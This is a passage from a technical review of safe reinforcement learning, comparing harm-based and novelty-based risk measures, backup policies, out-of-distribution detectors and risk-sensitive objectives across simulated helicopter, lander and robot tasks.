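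The memory changed a lot during the high-noise runs. The backup policy took the long way around the upper side of the obstacle. By trial 50 the agent had found a shorter path on that side, closer to the obstacle, and by trial 100 an even shorter one along the lower side. By trial 200 it had deleted the cases for the old route. The better policy was closer to the error states than the original, so in this task the agent had to give up some of its safety margin to improve.

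García and Fernández then raised the simulator's own noise from 0.1 to 0.3 and set σ to 0. The agent now took no exploratory actions and used the same memory that had previously produced no collisions, yet it kept hitting the walls. With still more noise, it collided in every episode, because a copied policy is safe only under conditions like those in which the agent copied it. This is the clearest evidence in their experiments that u can miss an increase in risk. The score for each state stayed the same because neither the memory nor θ had changed, even though the probability of harm had risen sharply.

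In the pole-balancing task, the agent had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the best policy led away from danger. The reward was highest when the pole was vertical and the cart was in the middle of the track, so the known region shrank towards the centre as the agent improved. In the high-noise runs, the failure rate more than halved, from 126 failures in the first 4,000 trials to 117 in the next 8,000.

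The helicopter has twelve state variables and four controls, and it crashes if it drifts more than 20 metres off target, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, or tilts or spins too far. In 5,000 episodes at σ = 0.0009 it never crashed, and its average reward was about −36,000 per episode, compared with −78,000 for the backup policy. Raising σ to 0.009 improved the average to about −15,100, which is near-optimal, but led to a small number of crashes.

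In the business simulator, the agent runs a company against five programmed competitors. It sets ten variables, such as prices and advertising, and goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10% of its net assets. It never went bankrupt with σ at 9 or below. It earned the most at σ = 90 but went bankrupt a few times.

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with Geibel and Wysotzki's harm-based method, adapted for continuous actions, and with an evolutionary method that had won the helicopter event in a 2009 competition. The evolutionary method starts from neural networks that imitate safe controllers and makes small random changes to them. In the helicopter task, its reward was slightly higher than PI-SRL's, at about −14,300 per episode, but it crashed significantly more often. Its crashes all came early in learning, whereas PI-SRL's came later, after its policy had moved away from the one it copied.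 In the business task, PI-SRL with σ = 90 had higher profits and fewer bankruptcies than either of the other methods.

In the helicopter task, the harm-based method took about 3,000 episodes to learn a useful estimate of ρ, after which crashes became much rarer. In the business task, 100 episodes did not produce enough bankruptcies for it to learn one. These results confirm that an agent learns to estimate harm late if it has to produce its own examples. They are weaker evidence that u is the better measure, because PI-SRL could also use a backup policy throughout, while the harm-based agent had only the copied policy to start from. None of the runs combined an estimate of ρ with the same backup policy, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of the risk measure from that of the backup policy.

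The quality of the initial policy also mattered. Starting from a helicopter policy that crashed occasionally, PI-SRL still learned a near-optimal one, but with more crashes during learning. When the initial policy crashed in nearly every episode, PI-SRL improved it somewhat and then stopped improving.

### Asking for help before the border

PI-SRL switches to the backup policy only once the agent has left the known region, which may be too late. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a helicopter that is already about to crash when it enters an unknown state, so the backup policy can only postpone the accident. Their second algorithm, PR-SRL, therefore makes the agent increasingly likely to use the backup policy as it approaches the border of the known region.

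PR-SRL replaces the step with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. With d for the distance to the nearest stored state, it is

u(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k/θ)(d + θ/k − θ)))

The agent follows the backup policy with probability u(s) and otherwise takes the stored action plus noise. The parameter k sets how steep the curve is, and θ/k shifts it to the left, so the agent starts using the backup policy at smaller distances. The equation in the postprint subtracts θ/k from the distance, which would shift the curve to the right. This looks like a sign error, since the text describes a shift to the left and the experimental counts fit only a leftward shift.

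For the helicopter's threshold of 0.3, the probability of asking depends on distance and k as follows:

| Distance to nearest case | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| k = 3 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| k = 6 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| k = 12 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Step function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

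With k = 1, the agent asks for help half the time even in a state identical to one in its memory. With k = 12, the curve is close to the old step function. At the threshold, the probability of asking for help is 0.73 for any k, so the agent still explores about a quarter of the time there.

These numbers are probabilities of asking for help. The abstract of the 2019 article describes the function as identifying the probability of ending in failure, but according to the body of the article, a high value only means that a state is unknown. A value of 0.5 at a distance of 0.25 does not indicate how often helicopters crash at that distance.

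PR-SRL also drops the separate copying stage. It starts with an empty memory, so the backup policy does all the flying at first, and the agent gradually takes over as it collects cases. When García and Fernández removed the copying stage from PI-SRL, the agent started with a lower reward but reached a similar one with a similar number of failures, so the stage was apparently unnecessary.

With a smooth curve, the agent makes two kinds of mistake that it does not make with a step function. It sometimes asks for help in a known state, which wastes an opportunity to explore, and sometimes explores in an unknown one, which may be dangerous. García and Fernández counted both in helicopter episodes of 6,000 steps. With k = 12 and no shift, the agent asked for help in 483 known states per episode and explored in 122 unknown ones. With the curve shifted to the left, it asked for help in 739 known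 states and explored in 47 unknown ones.

Over 5,000 helicopter episodes, PR-SRL with the shifted curve had no crashes for k = 1, 3 or 6, but some for k = 12. The pattern was the same over 100 episodes of the business simulator. Lower values of k reduced the reward, but k = 6 did about as well as PI-SRL in both tasks. Without the shift, crashes still occurred, but k = 6 led to fewer than PI-SRL.

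PI-SRL's step function always classifies states correctly as known or unknown, while PR-SRL with k = 6 regularly misclassifies them, yet only PI-SRL crashed. Correct classification therefore did not prevent accidents. The PR-SRL agent was safer because it often called the backup policy while still in the known region, where that policy had more room to correct its course.

Each figure is a mean of ten runs, so the helicopter result covers 50,000 episodes without a crash. The business result covers only 1,000, which is still compatible with a bankruptcy rate of about 0.3% per episode. The zeros also exclude failures that occurred while σ was being chosen. García and Fernández fixed σ at the value that had given PI-SRL the most reward in earlier experiments, some of which included failures.

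PR-SRL depends on its backup policy as much as PI-SRL does. It learned a near-optimal policy with far fewer crashes than PI-SRL, though not zero, when the backup policy crashed occasionally. Its performance fell sharply when the backup policy crashed constantly. García and Fernández tested both algorithms only in simulation and left tests on real machines to future work.

### Where distance misleads

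Both algorithms assume that nearby states have similar best actions and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Neither assumption holds where a small difference in state greatly changes the outcome. For example, a robot 2 centimetres from the edge of a drop is in a similar position to one 2 centimetres past it, but only the second falls. García and Fernández concede that if the edge of the known region coincides with the edge of the error states, the agent will often explore its way into an error.

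Distance can support a guarantee of safety if the agent has two more pieces of information. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a safety value g(s) that must not fall below a limit h, and assumes that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Suppose the agent's data show that g is at least l in a known state s′. A new state s is then certainly safe if

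l − L ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

The agent can therefore trust every state within a radius of (l − h)/L around s′. If the safety margin l − h is 0.6 and L is 2, the radius is 0.3, the same as the helicopter's threshold. If the margin is only 0.1, the radius shrinks to 0.05. A single θ for the whole state space ignores both the margin and L, so it will be too strict in some places and too loose in others. If g drops abruptly, no finite L exists, and being close to s′ does not guarantee safety. Under its assumptions, the method keeps an agent safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, but it needs to be given L and a starting region that is in fact safe.

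Euclidean distance also gives every variable the same weight per unit. If the designer switches a position from metres to centimetres, differences in that variable become a hundred times larger, and known states may become unknown. If ten readings that are irrelevant to the flight each differ by 0.1 from their stored values, they contribute a distance of √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32, which exceeds the helicopter's threshold. The agent would then ask for help in a situation it can handle. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a small change in one critical variable may leave the agent well within θ, and it would not ask for help it needs. García and Fernández used only tasks in which earlier work had used Euclidean distance successfully, and they mention learning a better distance measure as an alternative they did not pursue.

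Camera images make these problems much worse. Each pixel is a variable, so a change in the light can move the image of a familiar room far from every stored image, while a small obstacle changes only a few pixels. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) therefore measures novelty in the internal features that a robot's policy computes from its observations. Unusual features indicated failure better than unusual raw observations. The policy has learned to keep what matters for the task, so its features should vary less with irrelevant details. But they could also omit something that was never relevant in its training, such as the edge of a drop.

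*Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) instead estimates the risk of a newly discovered state from its similarity to states already known to be risky. It also assumes that similar states carry similar risk, and like other estimates of harm, it needs some record of danger to start from.

### Learned novelty detectors

Methods that work with images usually replace the case base with a neural network trained to recognise familiar inputs. An early example is the camera-guided robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017). One neural network predicts collisions from images to help steer the robot, and a second, called an autoencoder, detects when those predictions may be unreliable. The autoencoder compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs images well if they resemble its training data,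 so a large error suggests that the image is novel. The robot then switches to a slower, safe behaviour, with which it can also collect training data in the new surroundings. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone.

Another common detector, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error shrinks for inputs that resemble the training data and stays large for others. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* trains such a detector only on successful runs, so no examples of failure are needed, and sums the scores over a sliding time window.

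The detector becomes useless if the second network learns too well. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) used the prediction error as a cost for a learning agent to avoid. The input was 44 readings from the agent's own body sensors, and the second network matched the first almost immediately. The cost was then nearly constant, so the agent could learn nothing about safety from it. A prediction error can vanish in states where the agent still doesn't know what to do, whereas a case base at least ties familiarity to an action that the backup policy once took in a nearby state.

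A learned novelty score needs a threshold, just as a distance does. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses novelty as one of the signals that control a robot's exploration noise, much as PI-SRL adds noise only in known states. It flags a state as novel when its score is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average of earlier scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this flags the most novel tenth of states. It adds each new score to the average only after the comparison, and caps extreme values, so that a burst of novel states does not raise the threshold enough to go unflagged. A relative threshold adapts to the task without hand-tuning, but it will flag about a tenth of states even when the robot is somewhere familiar.

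*Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) rewards the agent for travelling along the border of the reliable region without going far beyond it. The agent learns to seek out this border and keep moving, whereas PI-SRL reaches a similar border through random noise.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They trained a controller until it landed reliably, fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, and then introduced nine kinds of disturbance, from noisy sensors to a stuck engine control, a third of the way through the maximum flight time. The table gives average results for five of the detectors. The ranking score is the probability that a disturbed step scores higher than a normal step at the same point in a flight, so guessing gives 0.5. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold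 were low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps. The delay is the number of steps before the first alarm at the detector's own threshold, and flights with no alarm count as 334.

| Detector | Ranking score | False-alarm rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Statistics over a time window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Density of nearby training data | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
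| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, adjusted for how much each variable varies and how the variables vary together. This solves the problem of units, but the Mahalanobis detector still did worse than most of the others. The density detector is more like a case base, because it checks how much training data lies near the input. It scored an almost perfect 0.997 when the disturbance moved the observations to a range the lander had never seen.

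The density detector does not detect delayed sensor readings. If the lander receives its position from several steps earlier, each reading is still an ordinary state, so its distance from the training data is small. The best detector for this disturbance, which compares each new state with a prediction from the previous state and action, scored only 0.697. Another difficult disturbance changed only the effect of the main engine, and the best score there was 0.636. In both cases, the agent may be in a state that counts as known while its stored action no longer has the same effect. The parking car with noisier steering had a similar problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the related point that unfamiliarity in reinforcement learning concerns the agent's interaction with its environment, and that recognising it may require a sequence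 of inputs.

Simple statistics can improve detection. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of the readings over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. On standard tests, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong competing detectors and needed roughly 600 times less computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a more elaborate signal, which compares how likely a transition is forwards and in reverse, and found that it added nothing.

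The false-alarm rates in the lander benchmark are very high for an agent that hands over control at every alarm. The best detector would call in the backup policy on more than a third of normal steps, and Mahalanobis distance would do so on about three quarters. A stricter threshold avoids these false alarms but delays the handover. The detector with the best ranking score used a strict threshold, set at the highest score it gave on a set of normal flights. It took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, by which time a lander may well have crashed. The detector based on time windows ranked almost as well and reacted in 49 steps, so it would be the better choice for triggering the backup policy.

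Mittag and colleagues measured only detection and did not connect the alarms to a backup policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such alarms cannot guarantee safety, because a missed alarm lets dangerous operation continue and too many false alarms lead operators to ignore them. Even a timely, correct alarm helps only if the backup policy can handle what has gone wrong. If the lander's main engine has changed, a backup policy designed for the old engine may fail for the same reason as the agent.

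## Whether harm or ignorance should drive the risk function

A case base or novelty detector can report that a state is unknown, but that alone is no reason to treat the state as risky. García and Fernández supply the reason in parts over their two articles. Put together, it has four premises:

- An agent cannot label a state as harmful until it has met harm there.
- In an unknown state, the agent has no action that its experience supports.
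- Acting without such support raises the chance of damage.
- A safer fallback exists, namely the backup policy.

If all four hold, the agent should hand over control when it enters an unknown state. This does not imply that unknown states are dangerous, and García and Fernández acknowledge in their later article that such states need not be.

### Testing the premises

An agent with no outside information must encounter harm before it can label it, but many agents have some outside information. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, give their agent sensors that show which squares within a few steps are unsafe, so it can recognise a drop without falling. A failure predictor can also apply labels from similar states, as the SAFE detector did for new tasks. However, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, warn that a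 learned estimate of failure should be trusted only near the states it was trained on. An agent therefore still has to encounter harm first when its sensors do not show the harm and nothing in its data resembles it.

In a case base, an unknown state has no supported action by definition. The definition is less clear for a neural network, which outputs an action for every input. Some of these actions will be good, but the agent has no evidence about which ones. Support in known states can also be weaker than it appears, as when PI-SRL's parking policy started hitting walls after only the noise had changed.

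García and Fernández treat it as certain that an agent is more likely to come to harm when it does not know what to do. How much more likely depends on the environment. If a fraction q of the actions available in a state lead to harm, an agent that picks one at random comes to harm with probability q. For a helicopter close to the ground, q may be near 1, while in corridor B it is 0. The premise is a generalisation about the states an agent will probably meet. It is plausible for a machine that needs constant correction to stay in the air, but much less plausible for a robot that can simply stop.

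The fallback has to meet only a low standard, since García and Fernández require the backup policy's actions to be safer than random ones. An agent that has trained for a while may also do better than random in a new state. Handing over reduces the chance of harm only if

ρ_backup(s) < ρ_agent(s)

and the ignorance score u measures neither side. It serves as a rough substitute for the right-hand side, because the agent has less reason to expect its own risk to be low the further it is from its experience. This works only if the backup policy stays competent in the same states. A hand-written rule for levelling a helicopter may cover every angle of tilt, but a controller that copies normal flights probably does not.

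### What distance from experience leaves out

Known states, such as those in corridor A, can be dangerous. Hoque and colleagues point to bottlenecks, which are familiar stages of a task that leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork close to a person's mouth. A robot may have done this hundreds of times and still need help. PI-SRL avoids the problem only by making an assumption about harm, namely that the known region contains no error states.

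The ignorance score also leaves out how bad the harm would be. An unknown 2-centimetre step and an unknown cliff both score 1. Harm-based risk in its basic form has the same fault. A designer can fix it there by replacing the 0-or-1 signal with one that grows with the damage, but the ignorance score cannot include such a signal.

A state can also become known without becoming safer. Suppose the backup policy's action in some state leads to a crash one time in ten. If the first visit goes well, as it does nine times in ten, the agent stores the action, and u drops from 1 to 0 while ρ stays at 0.1. PI-SRL's rule of discarding bad episodes does not help, because it removes only the evidence of the crashes.

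### Curiosity and caution

Exploration bonuses reward the very quantity that the ignorance score penalises. A common bonus for an action a in state s is

b(s, a) ∝ 1/√n(s, a)

where n counts how often the agent has taken that action there. With a constant of 1, the bonus would be 0.1 for corridor A after 100 crossings and 1 for a corridor the robot had crossed once. A curious agent adds b to its reward. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, subtract it instead, to train an agent from a fixed set of recordings. Even the detectors are the same. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) puts to cautious use a novelty measure that other researchers had introduced as a bonus for curiosity.

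Changing the sign of the bonus in the reward is not quite enough. The recordings contain only actions that somebody took, for which the bonus is close to zero, so subtracting it from their rewards changes almost nothing. The error enters when the agent estimates the value of the next state and picks an action there that the recordings lack. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the bonus at that point and train towards

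r + γ max_a′ [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

They attribute the opposite signs to whether the agent can correct its mistakes. An agent that acts in the environment and overrates an action will try it, get a disappointing return and lower its estimate. An agent that learns from recorded data never gets this correction, so its mistake stays and spreads to the values of other states.

Safe exploration lies between these cases. If the robot overrates corridor B, it discovers the mistake without harm, but in corridor C it discovers the mistake by falling. The right sign for the bonus depends on whether the agent can survive being wrong, which novelty does not measure.

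### The case for harm

Designers want to prevent damage, and familiarity matters only as evidence about damage. Harm-based risk measures damage directly, in units that people outside the project can understand. An operator can decide to accept a 5% chance of overflow, but has no comparable way to judge whether a distance threshold of 0.3 is acceptable for a helicopter. Harm-based risk also depends on the policy, so an agent can reduce it by acting better.

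The usual objection to basing risk on harm is that estimates of harm fail in states where the agent has no data. Simulators, weaker agents and staged failures can supply examples of harm, but for a state unlike any of these examples, the estimate still comes from a default or from extrapolation.

Bayesian statistics offers a more careful answer, which is to state the assumptions openly. The robot starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible chances of falling in a corridor, and updates it after each crossing. A Beta(a, b) prior works like a falls in a + b imaginary earlier crossings. After f falls in n real crossings, the expected chance of falling is

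(a + f) / (a + b + n)

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A Beta(1, 19) prior suits a building where drops are rare.

| Corridor | Falls / crossings | Expected chance, uniform prior | Expected chance, Beta(1, 19) prior | Ignorance score u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 100 | 31/102 = 0.30 | 31/120 = 0.26 | 0 |
| B | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1 |

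The robot should stay in A under the uniform prior but try B or C under the other, although it has the same data in both cases. The expected chance of a fall in A always lies between the prior's mean and the observed 0.30, so the ranking of the corridors depends only on whether the prior's mean is above or below 0.30, and more crossings of A would not settle it. The ignorance scores are the same under both priors, but they rank the corridor with 30 falls first.

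Even with the uniform prior, A is not always the better choice. Suppose a fall would destroy the robot and it has to make several crossings, all in the same corridor. Its chance of surviving one crossing is 0.70 in A and 0.50 in B or C. For five crossings, the chances are almost equal, at 0.170 in A and 0.167 in B or C. For six, B or C is better, at 0.143 compared with 0.121 in A, because an untried corridor may turn out to be harmless every time, whereas A stays dangerous. A robot that minimised the ignorance score would never account for this.

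### Ranking options and handing over control

Part of the dispute comes from using "risk" for two different purposes. An agent may need a quantity to minimise or limit when ranking its options, or a trigger for handing control to a backup policy.

Harm-based risk suits ranking options, because they differ in how likely they are to cause damage and the agent has to weigh this against reward. A robot that minimised ignorance would stay in corridor A forever, and it could not distinguish corridor B from corridor C, which is the comparison that matters most.

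A trigger has to work as soon as the agent enters a new state, before it has any data about that state, and the ignorance score can do this. The score overstates the danger of harmless states, but that matters less here because an unnecessary handover in corridor B loses only time and a chance to learn. In corridor A, however, the score would never trigger a handover. A trigger therefore also needs an estimate of harm for states the agent knows.

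Hoque and colleagues built a trigger of this kind for robots that learn by imitating a person. They train several copies of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations and measure novelty by how much the copies' actions differ. They also train a critic Q_G that estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal, and define risk as 1 − Q_G. A person takes over if either score exceeds its threshold. Because a novel state triggers a handover regardless of risk, the risk score affects the outcome only in familiar states, where the critic has training data. The robot regains control only when its actions are close to the person's and its risk score is below the median of past scores. These conditions are stricter than those for the handover, to keep control from switching back and forth.

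The designers compared this trigger with versions that used only one of the scores, in a simulation where a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. They set each threshold so that about 1% of past states exceeded it.

| Trigger | Success without help | Success with help | Requests per successful episode with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |
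| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |

The two policies trained with a single trigger were equally good on their own, so the difference between 12 and 18 probably reflects the timing of their help requests. With 20 trials each, the difference could still be due to chance. The improvement from 49 to 73 is firmer evidence that the scores complement each other in training. "Risk" in this experiment meant failing at the task, and a stuck ring causes no damage. The result may not apply to rare accidents, for which a critic would have far fewer examples.

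### Raising harm estimates where data are thin

Another way to combine the measures is to keep one number for harm and raise it where the agent has little data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a critic Q_C(s, a) to overestimate the probability of failure. Its training objective has the usual term, which pulls the estimate towards a target T based on what happened next, and a second term with weight α. This second term raises Q_C for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. If the critic were a table, a single update would give

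Q_C(s, a) = T(s, a) + α [π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1]

where β(a|s) is the share of the stored data in state s with action a. Take α = 0.1 and an action that makes up 10% of the data but that the policy now picks 40% of the time. Its estimate rises by 0.3. If the policy matches the data, nothing changes, and an action that the policy has largely abandoned gets a lower estimate.

The correction applies to unfamiliar actions in states that appear in the data. It would work well at the junction of the three corridors, because the estimates for B and C would rise as soon as the policy began to favour them. Inside corridor C, the robot would be in states missing from the data. The objective has no term for those states, so the estimate there depends on how the network extrapolates.

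The agent uses the critic to filter its actions. It accepts an action if Q_C is at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and F is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002. If F exceeds χ, the limit is negative and no action should pass. In practice, the agent draws 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, even if that is above the limit. It has no backup policy, so the critic ranks actions but never triggers a handover.

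The method comes with a bound on the failure probability after each update, which holds with high probability:

V_C ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error, Δ is the critic's average overestimate and δ limits how far each update may change the policy. ε_C is the largest expected change in failure probability, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C. The bound is therefore informative only if ε_C is tiny or the critic overestimates by enough to cancel the last term.

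The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including driving a car while avoiding traps, using an arm to push a block that could topple, and teaching a four-legged robot to walk. With χ at 0.03, the method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. A rival method that estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between several critics also got close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic got there much sooner. With χ at 0, the average number of failures took about 500 episodes to become very low.

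Later methods raise the estimate in other ways. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several cost critics and uses the highest prediction. If three critics predict costs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the agent uses 0.20 instead of the average of 0.08. Taking the maximum is a heuristic, since critics trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same direction. Ju and colleagues use the standard deviation of their safety estimate to set how strongly a filter corrects the robot's actions. *SHAPO* (2026) leaves the critic unchanged and makes the policy updates pessimistic where recent data are scarce. It reduced the total number of failures and the share of episodes with very high costs on standard simulated tasks.

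### Confidence that the risk is below a limit

Mitta and colleagues attach a level of confidence to the risk estimate. Their agent can see which nearby squares are unsafe, but it does not know where its actions will take it. For each state and action, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. This amounts to keeping a count for each possible next state. Each count starts at a prior value and rises by 1 whenever the agent observes that transition. A next state's expected probability p̄ is its count divided by the total.

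The agent then estimates the chance of entering an unsafe state within m steps. It gives visible unsafe states a risk of 1, starts all others at 0 and works backwards:

ρ̄_{n+1}(s, a) = Σ_s′ p̄(s′|s, a) min_b ρ̄_n(s′, b)

The minimum means that the agent assumes it will act as safely as it can after the first step. It also approximates the variance V of its belief about this risk. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how far a quantity is likely to lie above its mean, then gives a level Φ that the true risk stays below with confidence C:

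Φ = ρ̄ + √( V C / (1 − C) )

The agent chooses among the actions whose Φ is within a limit Φ_max, favouring those with higher expected reward. If none qualifies, it enters a safety mode and takes the action with the lowest expected risk.

With C = 0.9, the bound lies three standard deviations above the mean. For the three corridors, where the only outcomes are falling and not falling, it comes out as follows:

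| Corridor and prior | Expected risk | Standard deviation | Φ at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, uniform | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.44 |
| B or C, uniform | 0.50 | 0.289 | Above 1 |
| A, Beta(1, 19) | 0.26 | 0.040 | 0.38 |
| B or C, Beta(1, 19) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.19 |

Suppose the limit is 0.33. With the uniform prior, no corridor qualifies, and the safety mode picks A. With the Beta(1, 19) prior, only B and C qualify, so the robot enters a corridor it has never tried, which the method rates as safe enough with 90% confidence. The variance is not a useful warning of this lack of experience, because the optimistic prior counts as 20 imaginary crossings and makes the robot's belief about an untried corridor almost as narrow as its belief about A.

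Another weakness is that the required confidence falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, no matter which actions it has tried there. After the robot had visited the junction 100 times, the method would require little confidence even for corridors the robot had never entered.

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge to the goal. A move went in the chosen direction 96% of the time, and the agent could see two steps ahead. They tried three priors: one that carried no information, one that matched the true probabilities, and a weaker one that implied moves would succeed only 75% of the time. The table gives averages over ten agents for the version where agents could move in four directions or stay put.

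| Prior | Limit Φ_max | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 75% success | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| 75% success | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Correct | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

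With the uninformative prior, a stricter risk limit raised the agent's failure rate from 11% to 28% of episodes. The longer version of the paper, *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explains why. When the agent first sees an unsafe square, it estimates that every action exceeds the 1% limit and enters safety mode. Its estimates don't yet show which action is safest, so it picks one at random. If it stays put and nothing bad happens, staying then has the lowest estimated risk, so it keeps staying. In one run, the agent stayed beside the unsafe square until it slipped off its own square.

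At the 1% limit, the 75% prior led to far fewer failures than the correct one, because an agent that expects to slip often stays further from the edge. But with diagonal moves added, the same prior and limit produced only 17.6 crossings and 14.5 failures in 500 episodes. In most episodes, the agent neither reached the goal nor failed. Raising the limit to 0.33 gave 444.7 crossings and 38.9 failures.

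The proof that the risk estimate converges to the true risk assumes that the agent keeps trying every reachable action in every reachable state. A cautious agent does not do this, so its prior can continue to determine the risk estimates for the actions it rejects.

### Counting ignorance as a failure or a cost

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat entering an unknown situation as a failure in itself. They use a simulated car that must avoid two regions to show why a filter based only on harm can be unsafe. The world model's training data had no examples of the car entering one of the regions. For a move into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside, and the filter rated the move as safe.

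Their filter, called UNISafe, uses a safety margin that is negative for both kinds of failure:

margin = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here z is the world model's internal description of the state, and ℓ(z) is negative if a classifier recognises a known failure. The uncertainty u measures how much several predictors disagree about the next state, after subtracting the randomness that each of them predicts. When u exceeds the threshold ε, it makes the margin negative, and κ sets its scale. The filter uses the world model to find the action that maximises the lowest future margin, so it can intervene before the uncertainty becomes high, while the robot can still recover.

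Seo and colleagues set ε so that a chosen share of familiar transitions, such as 95%, falls below it. This guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed dangers, since they have no examples of unknown failures to calibrate on. In simulation and on a real arm playing Jenga, the filter prevented failures that the training data did not cover. It would keep the corridor robot out of C, but also out of B while its model remained uncertain.

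A robot that never enters uncertain places cannot learn about them, so Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine caution in the real world with curiosity in simulation. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model that gives an uncertainty σ for each prediction and adds it to the cost of each step:

c(s, a) + λ ‖σ(s, a)‖

From this, it estimates the total cost of taking a proposed action and then following the backup policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far reaches a budget d, the backup policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, and the agent has incurred a cost of 6, expects 3 more and adds 2 for uncertainty. Ignoring discounting, the total is 11, so the backup policy takes over even though the expected total is only 9.

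In simulated runs of the learned model, the agent earns extra reward for reaching uncertain states and can try unsafe behaviour without causing real damage. A simulated episode ends wherever the real agent would have to hand over to the backup policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more by itself. In real episodes, it collects data where the model is uncertain, as long as it stays within the budget. As the model improves, the agent's cost estimates become less pessimistic.

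Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. SOOPER was safer and performed better than competing methods on two sets of simulated tasks, and it learned safely on real hardware. The proof assumes a backup policy that meets the budget under every model consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. It also assumes that the model's uncertainty range contains the true dynamics, and that small changes in state or action have effects of a known maximum size. The drop in corridor C would probably break this last assumption.

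## Risk-sensitive objectives in states the agent does not know

Changing an agent's objective can also make it more cautious. Risk-sensitive objectives weigh bad outcomes more heavily than a plain average does. Geibel and Wysotzki's method weighs the return against the probability of harm, but most other risk-sensitive objectives use only the return and penalise some feature of its distribution. In an unknown state, the agent has no returns of its own from which to estimate that distribution, so it has to rely on a default, a model or a prior.

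### The worst case

The most cautious goal is to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. With G for the return of an episode and Ω_π for the set of episodes that can occur under policy π, the agent looks for

max_π min_{Ω_π} G

García and Fernández illustrate the difference this makes with an example that Heger published in 1994:

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
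| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

An agent that maximises the expected return chooses π, which gains 1 point on average and can lose 266. A worst-case agent chooses μ.

Heger also proposed a learning rule that keeps the lowest value that experience has suggested for each action so far:

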